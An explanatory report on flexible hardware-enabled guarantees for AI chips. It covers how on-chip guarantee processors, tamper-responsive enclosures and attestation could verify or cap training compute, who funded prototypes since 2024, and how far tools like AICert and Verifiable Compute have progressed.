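# Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips: prototypes, engineering roadmaps and the distance to deployment since 2024

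## What a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee is, and what counts as a working one

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG) is a proposed addition to the chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. It would let the chips' owner prove to an outsider what the chips have done, or accept limits on what they can do in future. Authorised parties could change the rules after installation. The design has two parts. A guarantee processor, a small chip simple enough for outsiders to audit, observes the AI chip, checks its use against the rules and signs the result with a cryptographic key. A secure enclosure, a physical barrier around both chips, protects them from tampering. A "guarantee" here is a checkable claim about past or future use, for instance that a training run stayed below a certain number of arithmetic operations.

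### Inside an AI data centre

AI chips (also called accelerators), such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, do simple arithmetic very fast on large blocks of numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside each accelerator holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and intermediate results. A general-purpose processor, the host CPU, loads the programs and sends the accelerator its instructions. A card called the network interface controller (NIC) connects the machine to the others in the building.

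In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) use Nvidia's NVL72 to show how these parts fit together. This liquid-cooled system fills one or two racks and has 72 Blackwell-generation GPUs in 18 trays. Each tray holds four GPUs, two CPUs and four NICs. NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, joins every GPU to every other through nine switches. The NICs connect to a back-end network that lets several racks work on the same job. A separate front-end network carries traffic to the internet and to storage, and a third network is for monitoring the hardware.

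Data traffic is heavier closer to the chip. An H100, from the generation before Blackwell, exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its HBM, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection that leads to the wider network. Monitoring an accelerator therefore requires choosing between a convenient connection that misses part of the data and a faster one that is hard to reach.

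An outsider has little to rely on except the owner's word. Petrie and Aarne imagine a developer who claims to use 80% of a data centre to answer users' queries and 20% to train models, but is using all of it for one training run. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed in training as a proxy for a model's capability, and thresholds based on that number are only as reliable as the count.

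Export-control officials care more about where the chips are. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses hardware that reports a chip's location, so that owners can show their chips have not gone to a restricted buyer. Customers want to know whether an answer came from the model the provider advertises. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses this with cryptographic proofs, and suggests that they could also help verify compliance with requirements on the pace of AI development.

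The problem is harder between rival states. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) explains to a general audience that a country that slows down alone may fall behind. Each side would therefore want evidence about what the other is doing. An inspector trusted by both sides could provide it, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think one would be extremely difficult to find or create, and propose using the hardware in that role instead.

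### One example: a cap of 10^26 operations

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may spend more than 10^26 FLOP on training a single model. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16,000 of them would reach that limit in about six months. To count the operations, Petrie and Aarne would place the guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path as an interlock, a component through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass.

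The operator first switches each accelerator off long enough to clear its memory, then on again. The guarantee processor starts a session with a new identifier and a counter at zero, and adds to the counter as the accelerator works. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the guarantee processor attaches its log, which lists every accelerator whose work could have fed into that data, with a FLOP figure for each. The receiving accelerator's guarantee processor merges this list with its own by adding any missing accelerators and keeping the higher figure for any accelerator on both lists. The sum of the figures is the number of FLOP that could have contributed to the data the receiving accelerator now holds.

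The list records each accelerator's operations separately because a single running total, though simpler, would double-count operations when data return to an accelerator that has already processed them. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and passes the result to B, which does 1,000 more and passes it back with a total of 3,000. If A added that total to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations. The list shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million accelerators, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

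When training ends, the guarantee processors can condense their lists into a signed certificate that the model was trained with fewer than 10^26 FLOP, without revealing the exact figure or the training method. If the agreement sets a hard limit, they can also halt the run when it reaches that limit.

The obvious way to cheat is to stop just short of the cap, export the half-trained model and bring it back as "data" for a fresh run. Against this, the guarantee processor can record a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of whatever comes in from outside. The data then pass only if an auditor has vouched for their origin, or if the same hash was already on record some months earlier. With a three-month wait, Petrie and Aarne reckon that reaching 10^27 FLOP in instalments would take at least 30 months. (Ten runs have nine gaps between them, so 27 months of waiting plus the running time is nearer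 the mark.)

The design needs an enclosure because the accounting fails if the owner can open the server and reset the counter, copy the signing key or run a cable around the interlock. It also needs an accurate count from each accelerator, whether from the chip's own performance counters, the code it receives or its power draw. Petrie and Aarne assume that such a count is available. The scheme adds up the local counts but does nothing to ensure they are accurate.

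### Proving the past and binding the future

In software, the certificate and the hard stop are close relatives. Physically they call for different enclosures.

Verification concerns what has already happened. The owner wants others to believe the certificate and would lose by getting caught, so the owner is what security engineers call a covert adversary, someone who cheats only if the cheating can stay secret. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that somebody has opened it, may be enough here. Inspectors can examine a random sample, and because a forbidden training run needs many chips, even imperfect seals make discovery likely. Covert cheating can still involve many people. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees took part, and think a state might assign hundreds of people to such an effort.

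Enforcement may have to work against an owner who no longer cares about being caught. A government that has decided to break a treaty openly is an overt adversary, with perhaps thousands of specialists and no reason to hide the broken seals. The enclosure therefore has to be tamper-responsive, meaning that it detects a breach and reacts before the attacker reaches the logic inside. Part of that reaction is to erase the signing key so that the chip can issue no more certificates, but the accelerator can still multiply matrices without a key. To hold an overt adversary to a cap, the response also has to disable the accelerator permanently.

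Verification and enforcement also handle new rules differently. Under verification, owners can choose whether to install an update, because each certificate identifies the set of rules it covers. Under enforcement, owners could avoid a rule they disliked by not installing it, so the accelerator has to stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. Petrie and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, the binding commitment, in which owners put their own chips under a rule that they cannot lift for a set period.

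A certificate for one model does not rule out a second, larger model. To rule that out, a developer would have to produce certificates for every workload and show that together they account for the full capacity of its data centres, a procedure known as compute accounting. This accounting would not cover chips without a flexHEG, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would stay in operation for years with limited guarantees or none.

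### From export controls to a general design

The immediate forerunners of the idea dealt with export controls. In January 2024 Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a working paper on hardware mechanisms that might exempt some chips from US export restrictions. One of them would let a chip exchange data only with a fixed set of partners. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, was published the same month by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think-tank in Washington. It argued that export controls on their own have to be very broad to be effective, and so hurt the American firms that sell the chips. In its announcement, CNAS (2024) called the proposed remedy "on-chip governance" and addressed its recommendations to US policymakers.

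The flexHEG proposal followed in August 2024 and was intended for different users, a group of states that do not trust one another. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set two conditions. Nobody should be able to bypass the check, even with highly sophisticated tampering, without making the device permanently unusable. And the decision-makers should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo divided the system into a secure processor, the inputs it needs, tamper detection with on-device enforcement, and a power source that keeps the protections running when the chip is unplugged. It described convincing prototypes as possible by the end of 2025.

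*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), an interim report dated 23 August, described the design in more detail and still centred on enforcement. Any tampering would destroy the accelerator. The secure processor would also block the accelerator unless the processor regularly installed an update signed by a quorum of authorised parties, for example every three months.

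The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder where two of the four authors worked, commissioned the fuller version, a three-part report dated April 2025 that the authors posted on the preprint server arXiv in June. By then they had loosened the definition. In the original vision, which came from one of the four, David "davidad" Dalrymple, chips would apply an agreed set of rules entirely by themselves. They would be free of bugs and able to withstand any attack, and no authority would need to know who owned them.

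Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not live up to this. A chip cannot measure malicious intent, and no one could justify complete faith in an enclosure with no record of real use. Physical inspections would therefore be necessary, and inspectors would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. Designs that verify without enforcing anything came to count fully as flexHEGs. This broader definition is more realistic, but it also makes it easier to call something a flexHEG, so when someone claims to have built one, readers now also have to ask which kind.

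### Twenty-five design goals

Petrie and Aarne break the proposal down into 25 goals under six headings.

| Heading | Goals |
|---|---|
| Guarantees about past and future workloads | (1) general-purpose logic; (2) access to workload data; (3) accurate timekeeping; (4) ability to control the accelerator; (5) automated checking |
| Security against circumvention and data theft | (6) protection against non-invasive attacks; (7) resistance to invasive attacks; (8) confidential, authenticated communication; (9) confidential storage |
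| Updates by authorised parties | (10) secure update process |
| No backdoors | (11) no hidden surveillance or control; (12) no deliberate flaws; (13) integrity that third parties can verify |
| Little burden on developers | (14) low cost; (15) low power use; (16) compatible cooling; (17) standard racks and connections; (18) little effect on network speed; (19) few false positives; (20) little effect on reliability; (21) simple proof of compliance; (22) little effect on daily work |
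| Deployment in time for large build-outs | (23) readiness at scale by 2027; (24) support for different accelerators; (25) integration at short notice |

Nearly all of these requirements are reasonable individually, but it is hard to meet several in one device. The hardest combination is probably a strong enclosure (7) with cooling, false positives and reliability (16, 19 and 20). A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which has to pass through the barrier that keeps attackers out. Accelerators also fail often enough that technicians need access to them, while security favors keeping the enclosure permanently sealed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. If the device responds to tampering by destroying the chip,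 every false alarm also destroys an accelerator.

There is also little room for added cost. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider an increase of 1–2% tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% where regulation requires it and 20% with backing at the highest level. They estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic, which would serve goal 8, would use about 3% of the chip's computing power. Dedicated circuits might reduce that, but at 3% this one security feature could exceed the 1–2% limit by itself.

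Goals 10 and 11 are in tension. A channel that lets outsiders impose new rules is a means of control by design, and it differs from a backdoor in who holds the keys. Requiring several signatures helps. A minimal set of rules that owners could always return to would also help, but if somebody found a security hole in that fallback, nobody could patch it without the owners' cooperation.

There is also a tradeoff between speed and trust. The fastest route to deployment uses components already on the market. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect such components to have serious security limitations in a treaty between rivals, because manufacturers design for milder threats and rush to release chips before their competitors. A design that both sides had reviewed line by line would be more credible but would take longer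 to deploy.

### Grades of evidence

Petrie and Aarne add that systems meeting only some of the goals can still be useful in narrower settings. So there is no single answer to whether a system works, and a common measure is necessary.

Engineers often rate a technology's maturity using technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 to 9. At level 1 there is only a basic principle. At level 4 a component works in the laboratory, at level 7 a prototype of the whole system works in the environment where it will be used, and at level 9 the system has been proven in operation. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* rates its components between 2 and 6 and sets a target of 7 or above for all of them. Combining components at level 6 does not by itself produce a system at level 6. The scale also doesn't measure resistance to attack, so an enclosure could earn a high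 level after a year in a busy data centre without anyone having tried to break into it.

Most claims can be sorted into four grades by the kind of evidence behind them. The TRLs beside the grades are approximate.

- Paper design (TRL 1–2): somebody has specified the thing and argued that it would work. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes thousands of security blocks spread through a future AI chip, each of which would check for a current authorisation.
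- Bench test of a component (TRL 3–5): one part works in a laboratory. Researchers have built an enclosure that senses intrusion through changes in radio signals, though according to Petrie and Aarne they had tested it only with metal probes.
- Integrated prototype (TRL 5–7): several parts work together with an AI processor. The proof of concept that Petrie and colleagues described in August 2024 as under construction, from off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit, was aiming for this grade, without trying to meet every security requirement.
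- Commercial use (TRL 8–9): customers depend on it. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and judges their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Each grade applies only to the specific claim it was given for. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for newer cloud providers outside the United States. That is commercial use of a check on where chips are, but it is not evidence that anyone can count the FLOP in a training run. Likewise, *EnclaveX* (2026) lists Nvidia's H100, H200 and GB200 among the accelerators that now have trusted execution environments, which isolate code and data from the rest of the machine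 and can prove what software they loaded. A cap on training would also need a record of everything that happens after the software is loaded, which this proof does not provide.

OPAQUE, a company that promotes an open standard for locking model weights to approved hardware, has a public demo. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the demo runs on synthetic evidence and not on real chips, so it is no stronger as evidence about hardware than the paper designs.

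For verification, a working flexHEG would have to run an ordinary frontier workload with acceptable overhead, issue a signed claim that people outside the project can check, and accept new rules only from authorised parties. A hostile team with time and good tools should be unable to open it without leaving traces. For enforcement, it must also halt the accelerator when it reaches a set limit, and disable the accelerator before such a team can break in.

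## Who paid for prototypes, and what they were to deliver

Philanthropists provided most of the publicly listed money for flexHEG prototypes, and most of that came through one grant round in late 2024. The round began with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), a call for proposals with a deadline of 6 October. The fund helps a few wealthy donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, choose what to support.

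### What the fund asked for

The fund wanted to raise the necessary components from TRL 2–4 to TRL 6–7, roughly from laboratory parts to prototypes that work in realistic conditions. Grantees had 12 months to build and document their prototypes. The fund expected to make awards by the end of December 2024, so results would have been due around the end of 2025, the date the August memo had given for convincing prototypes.

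The call centred on a "firmware lawyer", the fund's name for a program on the chip that checks each job against rules that several parties control together. Every instruction would have to pass this check before the accelerator could load it. As in the August memo, the surrounding hardware had to prevent anyone from bypassing the check.

This is the enforcement version of a flexHEG, and a demanding one, because the fund expected on-chip checks to make chip registries, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary. Petrie and colleagues had dropped that expectation by April 2025, when the grantees were a few months into their work.

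The fund was less strict about physical security. It wanted protection against attackers with the resources of a state, but it did not require every attack to fail. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. If opening each chip is expensive and often destroys it, a state may decide that the attack isn't worth the cost, even though it could open a few.

The fund would pay for a prototype of one component, a design on paper, the integration of several parts, an attempt to break a design, or a constructive challenge to the assumptions behind flexHEGs, so no applicant had to build the whole system. Applicants set their own conditions for success and delivery dates. One example the fund gave of a deliverable was a prototype that met the applicant's criteria, with a video of it working and documentation that included the software, firmware, schematics and gateware (the configuration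 files for programmable chips). Another was a published report with the detailed design of a component, or a critique and revision of an existing design.

By default, grantees had to release all of this under open licences. The fund made an exception for work such as designing tamper-evidencing components, which may protect less well once attackers can study the designs. To speed up the work, the fund said it might offer an extra award to teams that finished by agreed dates.

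The fund could pay companies and individuals only in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. That excluded Chinese companies from work on a device that Chinese inspectors might one day have to trust. Open release therefore matters a good deal, because without it Chinese engineers would have to rely on the builders' account of how the device works.

### Nine grants

Four people evaluated the applications. Two of them, Matthew "Vaniver" Gray and Richard Mallah, agreed to be named publicly. For each application, an evaluator specified how much good each additional dollar would do. The donors specified in a similar way how much they wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and the donors made final adjustments. The method favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everybody mildly likes, so a grant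 does not show that all four thought the engineering would work. No evaluator publicly dissented from any grant, though the process allowed it.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2024) announced that funding from the call would total $4.1 million, just above its estimate of $1 million to $4 million. Of this, $2.7 million was to come from Tallinn, $1 million from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, and $0.4 million from the entrepreneur Blake Borgeson.

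| Grantee | Tallinn | FLI | Borgeson | Total | Public flexHEG output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,094,000 | – | $135,000 | $1,229,000 | None found |
| Earendil (Security Layers Project) | $682,000 | – | $96,000 | $778,000 | None found |
| Earendil (Standards Infrastructure Project) | $547,000 | – | $17,000 | $564,000 | None found |
| University of Southern California | – | $493,000 | $19,000 | $512,000 | Not assessed |
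| TamperSec | $376,000 | – | $85,000 | $461,000 | Hiring notice, no test results |
| Oregon State University | – | $254,000 | $17,000 | $271,000 | Not assessed |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute (two-thirds) and University of Massachusetts Amherst (one-third) | – | $209,000 | $24,000 | $233,000 | Not assessed |
| Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec | – | $23,000 | $6,000 | $29,000 | Not assessed |
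| Center for AI Safety | – | $21,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 | Not assessed |

These are recommendations, and some of the money may never have reached the grantees. The fund warned that a grant might not happen if the donors found it too difficult or slow to finalise, and that the list might grow later. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Grants* confirms that the institute took part in the round and lists its 2024 programme as "Funds allocated". This makes it more likely that the institute's million was paid out, but it does not show that each university received its share.

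Tallinn's money was all for three companies, and the Future of Life Institute's was all for universities and non-profits. Borgeson added a little to every grant. The companies' share was about $3 million, or 74% of the total. Earendil had the largest sum, $1,342,000 for two projects.

The list does not make clear what the grantees were supposed to build. The fund described every grant as general support and named a project only for Earendil. "Standards Infrastructure" could well mean documents and test procedures rather than a device.

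The sums also limit what the projects can be expected to deliver. Assuming an engineer costs $200,000 a year with overheads, which is probably low for chip designers in California, the whole round would pay for about 20 person-years, with nothing left for accelerators. At the same rate, the grants to Mila and the Center for AI Safety would each cover one person for six to eight weeks, so neither should be expected to produce hardware.

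### Money outside the round

Tallinn also supported prototypes directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* page lists grants that the fund initiates without applications, after a vote by a small anonymous group. The 2024 grants include $500,000 for the company Saturn Data "to support work on prototyping" flexHEGs. They also include $200,000 for the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure and $100,000 for Jacob Lagerros, both for flexHEG prototyping.

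Lagerros's grant appears twice, with the same amount, purpose and receiving charity. The four entries total $900,000 if both payments were made, or $800,000 if one entry is a duplicate. Either way, the donors had earmarked about $5 million for flexHEG work by the end of the 2024 round. These direct grants have a clearer purpose than those in the round, but the public entries list no deliverables or deadlines.

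ARIA contributed mainly to the design, through its staff's work on the interim report by Petrie and colleagues, and was not one of the round's three donors. The fund encouraged applicants to read the report before applying.

ARIA has since put public money into related problems. Its *Scaling Trust Call for Proposals* (2026) offered between £100,000 and £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. One track was for research that turns security known only from testing into provable guarantees and finds new "cyber-physical trust primitives" for AI agents. A flexHEG project might have fit this track, though the call addresses a broader problem.

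Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, planned for longer projects than the 2024 round did. It expected to award $2 million to $10 million through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which was open until 6 June 2025. Most of the call was for narrower devices than a flexHEG. Longview wanted prototypes that check a chip's location, limit how fast model weights can leave a machine, or make a chip depend on a valid licence. It also wanted enclosures that fit existing Nvidia GPUs, and teams to attack old and new security features.

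For flexHEGs, Longview was exploring a focused research organisation, a single body with full-time staff and one technical goal. It would start with a grant of $2 million to $10 million and aim to produce working flexHEGs within two to three years. Longview was considering this structure because it thought the hardware, firmware and security problems depended on one another and would take many person-years to solve.

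That is a fair criticism of the 2024 round, whether or not Longview intended it. Recipients of nine separate grants can bring their parts to TRL 6 without anyone being responsible for making those parts work together. The fund accepted proposals for integration, but its list of grants does not identify anyone who took on that work. The two timetables don't conflict, however, because a component in 12 months is much less to deliver than a working system in three years.

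Longview also set a more modest security goal. It thought that hardware probably could not stop an overt adversary, and that money was best spent on deterring covert ones. It expected that large chipmakers might design and manufacture any final product. A prototype from outside the industry could therefore succeed by answering a technical question or persuading a manufacturer, even if nobody installed it in a data centre.

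Funding for prototypes after mid-2025 is less clear. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.33 million in grants, none with flexHEGs in its stated purpose. The Center for AI Safety was the only grantee from the 2024 flexHEG round to be recommended again, for $289,000 in general support.

This does not necessarily mean a loss of interest. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center was to receive about $1 million, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Aarne worked when he co-wrote the interim report, $572,000. Both grants were for general support, which recipients can choose to spend on hardware research. For 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million across all its rounds, and planned to announce its recommendations in the autumn.

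Some advocates want governments to pay. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues for a publicly backed research programme, either modelled on DARPA, the American defence research agency, or run through a focused research organisation. Its case is partly commercial: more customers and countries could adopt AI with less risk if data centres could prove that they had not altered a customer's workload, and chip exporters could keep guarantees about how buyers use the chips. The proposal has no budget yet.

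### Workshops and demonstrations

The fund promised grantees a "light-touch community" of other flexHEG builders, and some of that community's activity is visible at public events. One team in the directory of PL Network, a network of technology projects, reports that it has hosted workshops, demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and other venues, and raised philanthropic seed funding. The team is designing open, tamper-proof hardware that can enforce policies such as export controls locally and disable itself after a violation. It does not describe what the prototypes did, so they could have ranged from a simple circuit board to a processor that stops a real training job.

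The AI Security Forum (2025) also scheduled a session on verification more generally, an hour with Mauricio Baker on 7 August 2025 about how to verify what a computing cluster is doing. He planned to give a technical overview, followed by questions and brainstorming, with a focus on software and machine-learning problems. The session was a way to recruit people to the field and did not require working hardware.

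Atlas Computing presented flexHEGs to a standards audience as a "research concept", according to *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report by the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Several sentences in the report's summary of the presentation match the 2024 funding call almost word for word, so standards officials were still hearing the original proposal.

At the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2025, a speaker named Mehmet described tests of commercial explosives as a way to destroy a GPU when somebody tampers with it (*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, 2025). Mehmet thanked the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Good Forever Foundation for financial support, without identifying a particular grant, and Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing for help with the project. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund named the Good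 Forever Foundation as the receiving charity for an individual researcher, so the foundation may have passed on the fund's money instead of adding its own.

### How to judge delivery

Each grant should be judged by whether the grantee met the conditions in its own application. The published list doesn't include those conditions, so an outsider has to start from the general terms of the round. The outsider first needs to find out when the donors finalised the grant, because the start of the 12 months depends on it. They can then look for the video, the documentation and the design files, and assess whether another competent team could rebuild the device from them.

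Maturity should be judged separately. A guarantee processor should count as TRL 6 or 7 only if it has checked an accelerator running a realistic workload. An enclosure would have to survive in a hot, working server without false alarms. A convincing delivery would also include a report from people who had tried to break the device. These tests should not apply to grantees who promised only a design or a critique, because the fund accepted published reports as deliverables on their own.

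Mehmet documented the GPU-destruction work well, publishing the set-up and outcome of all eight tests, including the failures, even though the fund's exception might have allowed some secrecy. The tests used an Nvidia P100, an accelerator several generations old, and covered only the destructive charge. Connecting the charge to a tamper sensor and building a container that is safe to ship and handle were still future work. This is a bench test of a component, at around TRL 3–5, which is below the round's target.

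TamperSec has shown much less in public. In a hiring notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h described a company that develops enclosures to stop attackers from modifying AI chips at the scale of nanometres. It was looking for an electronic engineer, an embedded-systems engineer and someone to develop the business. The notice is evidence that the company had a product in mind and planned to grow, but it contains no measurements. The fund allowed grantees to keep this kind of enclosure to themselves, so the lack of public detail doesn't indicate whether TamperSec's work succeeded.

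A brief web search turns up no flexHEG publication from Amodo Design or Earendil. This is also weak evidence, because results can appear under the name of an engineer or a project rather than the grantee. The detonator talk, for example, acknowledges the fund but names none of the nine grantees, so a search for their names would miss it.

The exception does not cover a guarantee processor, an interlock or the software for updating rules. These should be safe to publish, and rival governments would insist on reading the designs anyway. If a grantee received money for one of these and had released nothing a year after its deadline, the more likely explanation would be that the project had failed or been abandoned. The donors could settle much of the uncertainty, without helping anyone open an enclosure, by publishing whether they paid each grant, what the grantee promised and when the work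 ended.

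## Using the confidential-computing features that accelerators already have

The fastest way to build part of a flexHEG is to do it without adding hardware. Many servers with AI chips can already produce signed evidence about the software they run, and engineers can build guarantees on that evidence. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most straightforward route for outsiders, because ordinary software, unlike firmware, can run without the chipmaker's signature.

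Companies usually encrypt data on disk and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt them to work on them. The operating system, the software that divides a server into virtual machines and the cloud provider's administrative tools can then all read the memory, as elsiejang1 explains in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Confidential computing runs the workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which prevents all three from reading its memory.

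Cloud companies sell confidential computing as a way to protect privacy, but attestation matters more to an auditor. Attestation produces a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software loaded on it, which customers need before they send secrets to a remote machine. *ML Property Attestation using TEEs* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using attestation to prove how a developer trained a model, on what data, and which model produced a given answer.

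### From the hardware key to the signed log

The evidence depends on signing keys inside the chips. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, a company post from July 2026, each GPU is manufactured with a private key that software, firmware and the host machine can never read. The CPU needs its own key and TEE, which Intel calls TDX and AMD calls SEV-SNP.

When the server starts, the GPU runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. The CPU then creates an isolated environment called a confidential virtual machine and hashes the software it loads there. Changing even one byte of the software changes this hash, which is known as a measurement.

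The CPU and GPU still need a secure way to communicate. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how Nvidia's driver inside the virtual machine and the firmware on the GPU agree on a secret key using a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method for deriving a shared secret over a line that others can read. The driver and firmware then encrypt their messages and attach a tag to each one that exposes any alteration. Both sides also count messages, so an attacker can't record a valid one and resend it later.

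The GPU must then pass attestation before it accepts programs. An Nvidia service compares the GPU's signed report with a list of known-good values. Intel offers a service that covers both the CPU and the GPU. According to Intel's *GPU attestation*, this service collects evidence from each chip separately, checks the CPU's evidence itself, sends the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and returns the combined result.

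The evidence described so far covers only the software present at launch. Training scripts and data arrive later, so the virtual machine also needs a session key, which is a signing key for this one run. In the approach that Petrie and Aarne attribute to the company EQTY Lab, the hardware keys sign a record of the initial software, and the session key signs any data or code that the machine loads afterwards. The CPU can tie the session key to the machine by including a hash of the key's public half in the attestation report.

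The result is a log. If H is the hash function, a simple design would make each entry

E(n) = [label, H(item), H(E(n−1))]

and sign it with the session key. Because each entry contains the hash of the one before, nobody can delete or reorder entries in the middle without breaking the chain. A closing entry prevents someone from cutting off the end.

### A certificate for one model and one dataset

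Suppose a company says it trained a translation model, Heron, only on a licensed collection of texts, Harbour. An auditor sends the company a random number, which the attestation report must contain so that the company can't reuse an old report. After training, the company hands over the report and the log.

| Record | Contents | What the auditor compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation report | Identity and firmware of the chips, measurement of the software, hash of the session key, random number | The manufacturers' public keys, a build of the software that the auditor has reviewed, and the number sent |
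| Log entry 1 | Hash of the starting weights | Freshly generated random weights, or a base model with its own certificate |
| Log entry 2 | Hash of the training script and settings | The script that the auditor has read |
| Log entry 3 | Hash of Harbour | A hash of the auditor's own copy |
| Log entry 4 | Hash of the finished weights | A hash of the Heron file that the company distributes |

If everything matches, the auditor can certify that this script, run on these starting weights and this dataset, produced Heron. Adding a few extra documents to Harbour would change the third hash, and further training after the session would change the fourth.

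The auditor can't check the claim by repeating the training, because identical code and data can still produce different weights (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). Repeating a large run would also be very expensive. The log avoids both problems by recording the original run as it happens.

Most of the auditor's work is checking that Heron was trained "on nothing else". The reviewed software has to send every input through the logging function, including anything it downloads during training. If a script can open an unlogged network connection, the claim may be false even when all the signatures are valid. The claim may also be false if the starting weights came from an earlier run without a certificate, because Heron could have learned from any data before the log began.

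The company also has to show the auditor its script and data, which a frontier developer would be reluctant to do. Software inside the TEE could instead analyse the log and sign only the conclusion, though that is harder.

### AICert, Verifiable Compute and the Weight Custody Manifest

The closest public match to the Heron example is AICert, an open-source tool from the French start-up Mithril Security. The company and the Future of Life Institute, which supported the work, published the proof of concept in July 2024. A year earlier, Mithril had altered an open language model to spread misinformation and uploaded it to a public repository, to show that users couldn't tell where a model had come from. Millet's *AICert v1.0* presents the tool as a remedy.

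AICert relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component found in most servers. A TPM stores hashes in registers that software can extend but not freely overwrite. Extending a register replaces its value with a hash of the old value combined with the new measurement. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the steps. AICert starts a virtual machine on a cloud service, and the TPM records the firmware and operating system as they load. AICert then puts a hash of the inputs in register 14, runs the fine-tuning, and puts a hash of the outputs in register 8. It then requests a signed copy of all the registers from the cloud provider. Anyone who receives the certificate can confirm that it came from a genuine TPM and compare the hashes by hand.

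This design removes the need to trust the model's builder, but not the need to trust the cloud provider, which supplies a virtual TPM and runs the machines. Trusting the provider is reasonable when a small company rents servers from Microsoft. But the design doesn't help a government that wants to check a developer that runs its own data centres, because the builder is then also the provider.

Aguirre and Millet acknowledged the prototype's other limits. It worked only for fine-tuning, only on Microsoft's Azure cloud and only with data publicly available online. No third party had audited it or tested its resistance to attack. They were less careful when they suggested that a verifier could use it to confirm that fine-tuning had introduced no backdoors. According to Mithril's technical overview, AICert certifies only that particular code ran on particular data, and somebody else has to check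 what the code and data contain.

On the evidence scale, AICert is a bench test at about TRL 4 or 5. It used real GPUs, but they produced no attestation of their own. The project's next planned step was to connect AICert to Azure's confidential-computing GPUs.

EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute is more ambitious. According to AIwire (2024), it uses security features in Intel and Nvidia chips to keep a tamperproof record of every data object and piece of code in training and inference. It also checks AI systems against company policies and regulations while they run. EQTY Lab (2025) announced in July that it had deployed the system on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a cloud run by SCAN, a British provider, and that Accenture's public-sector laboratory in Brussels would test it.

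On the company's own account, that makes Verifiable Compute an integrated prototype, perhaps at TRL 6. The announcement is mostly about AI agents in government and business, and it doesn't give the size of any training run the system has recorded. The company promises a performance gain of more than 400,000 times over "conventional methods", which it doesn't name. The comparison may be with purely mathematical proofs of computation, which are very slow. If so, the figure doesn't measure how much the system slows down an ordinary workload.

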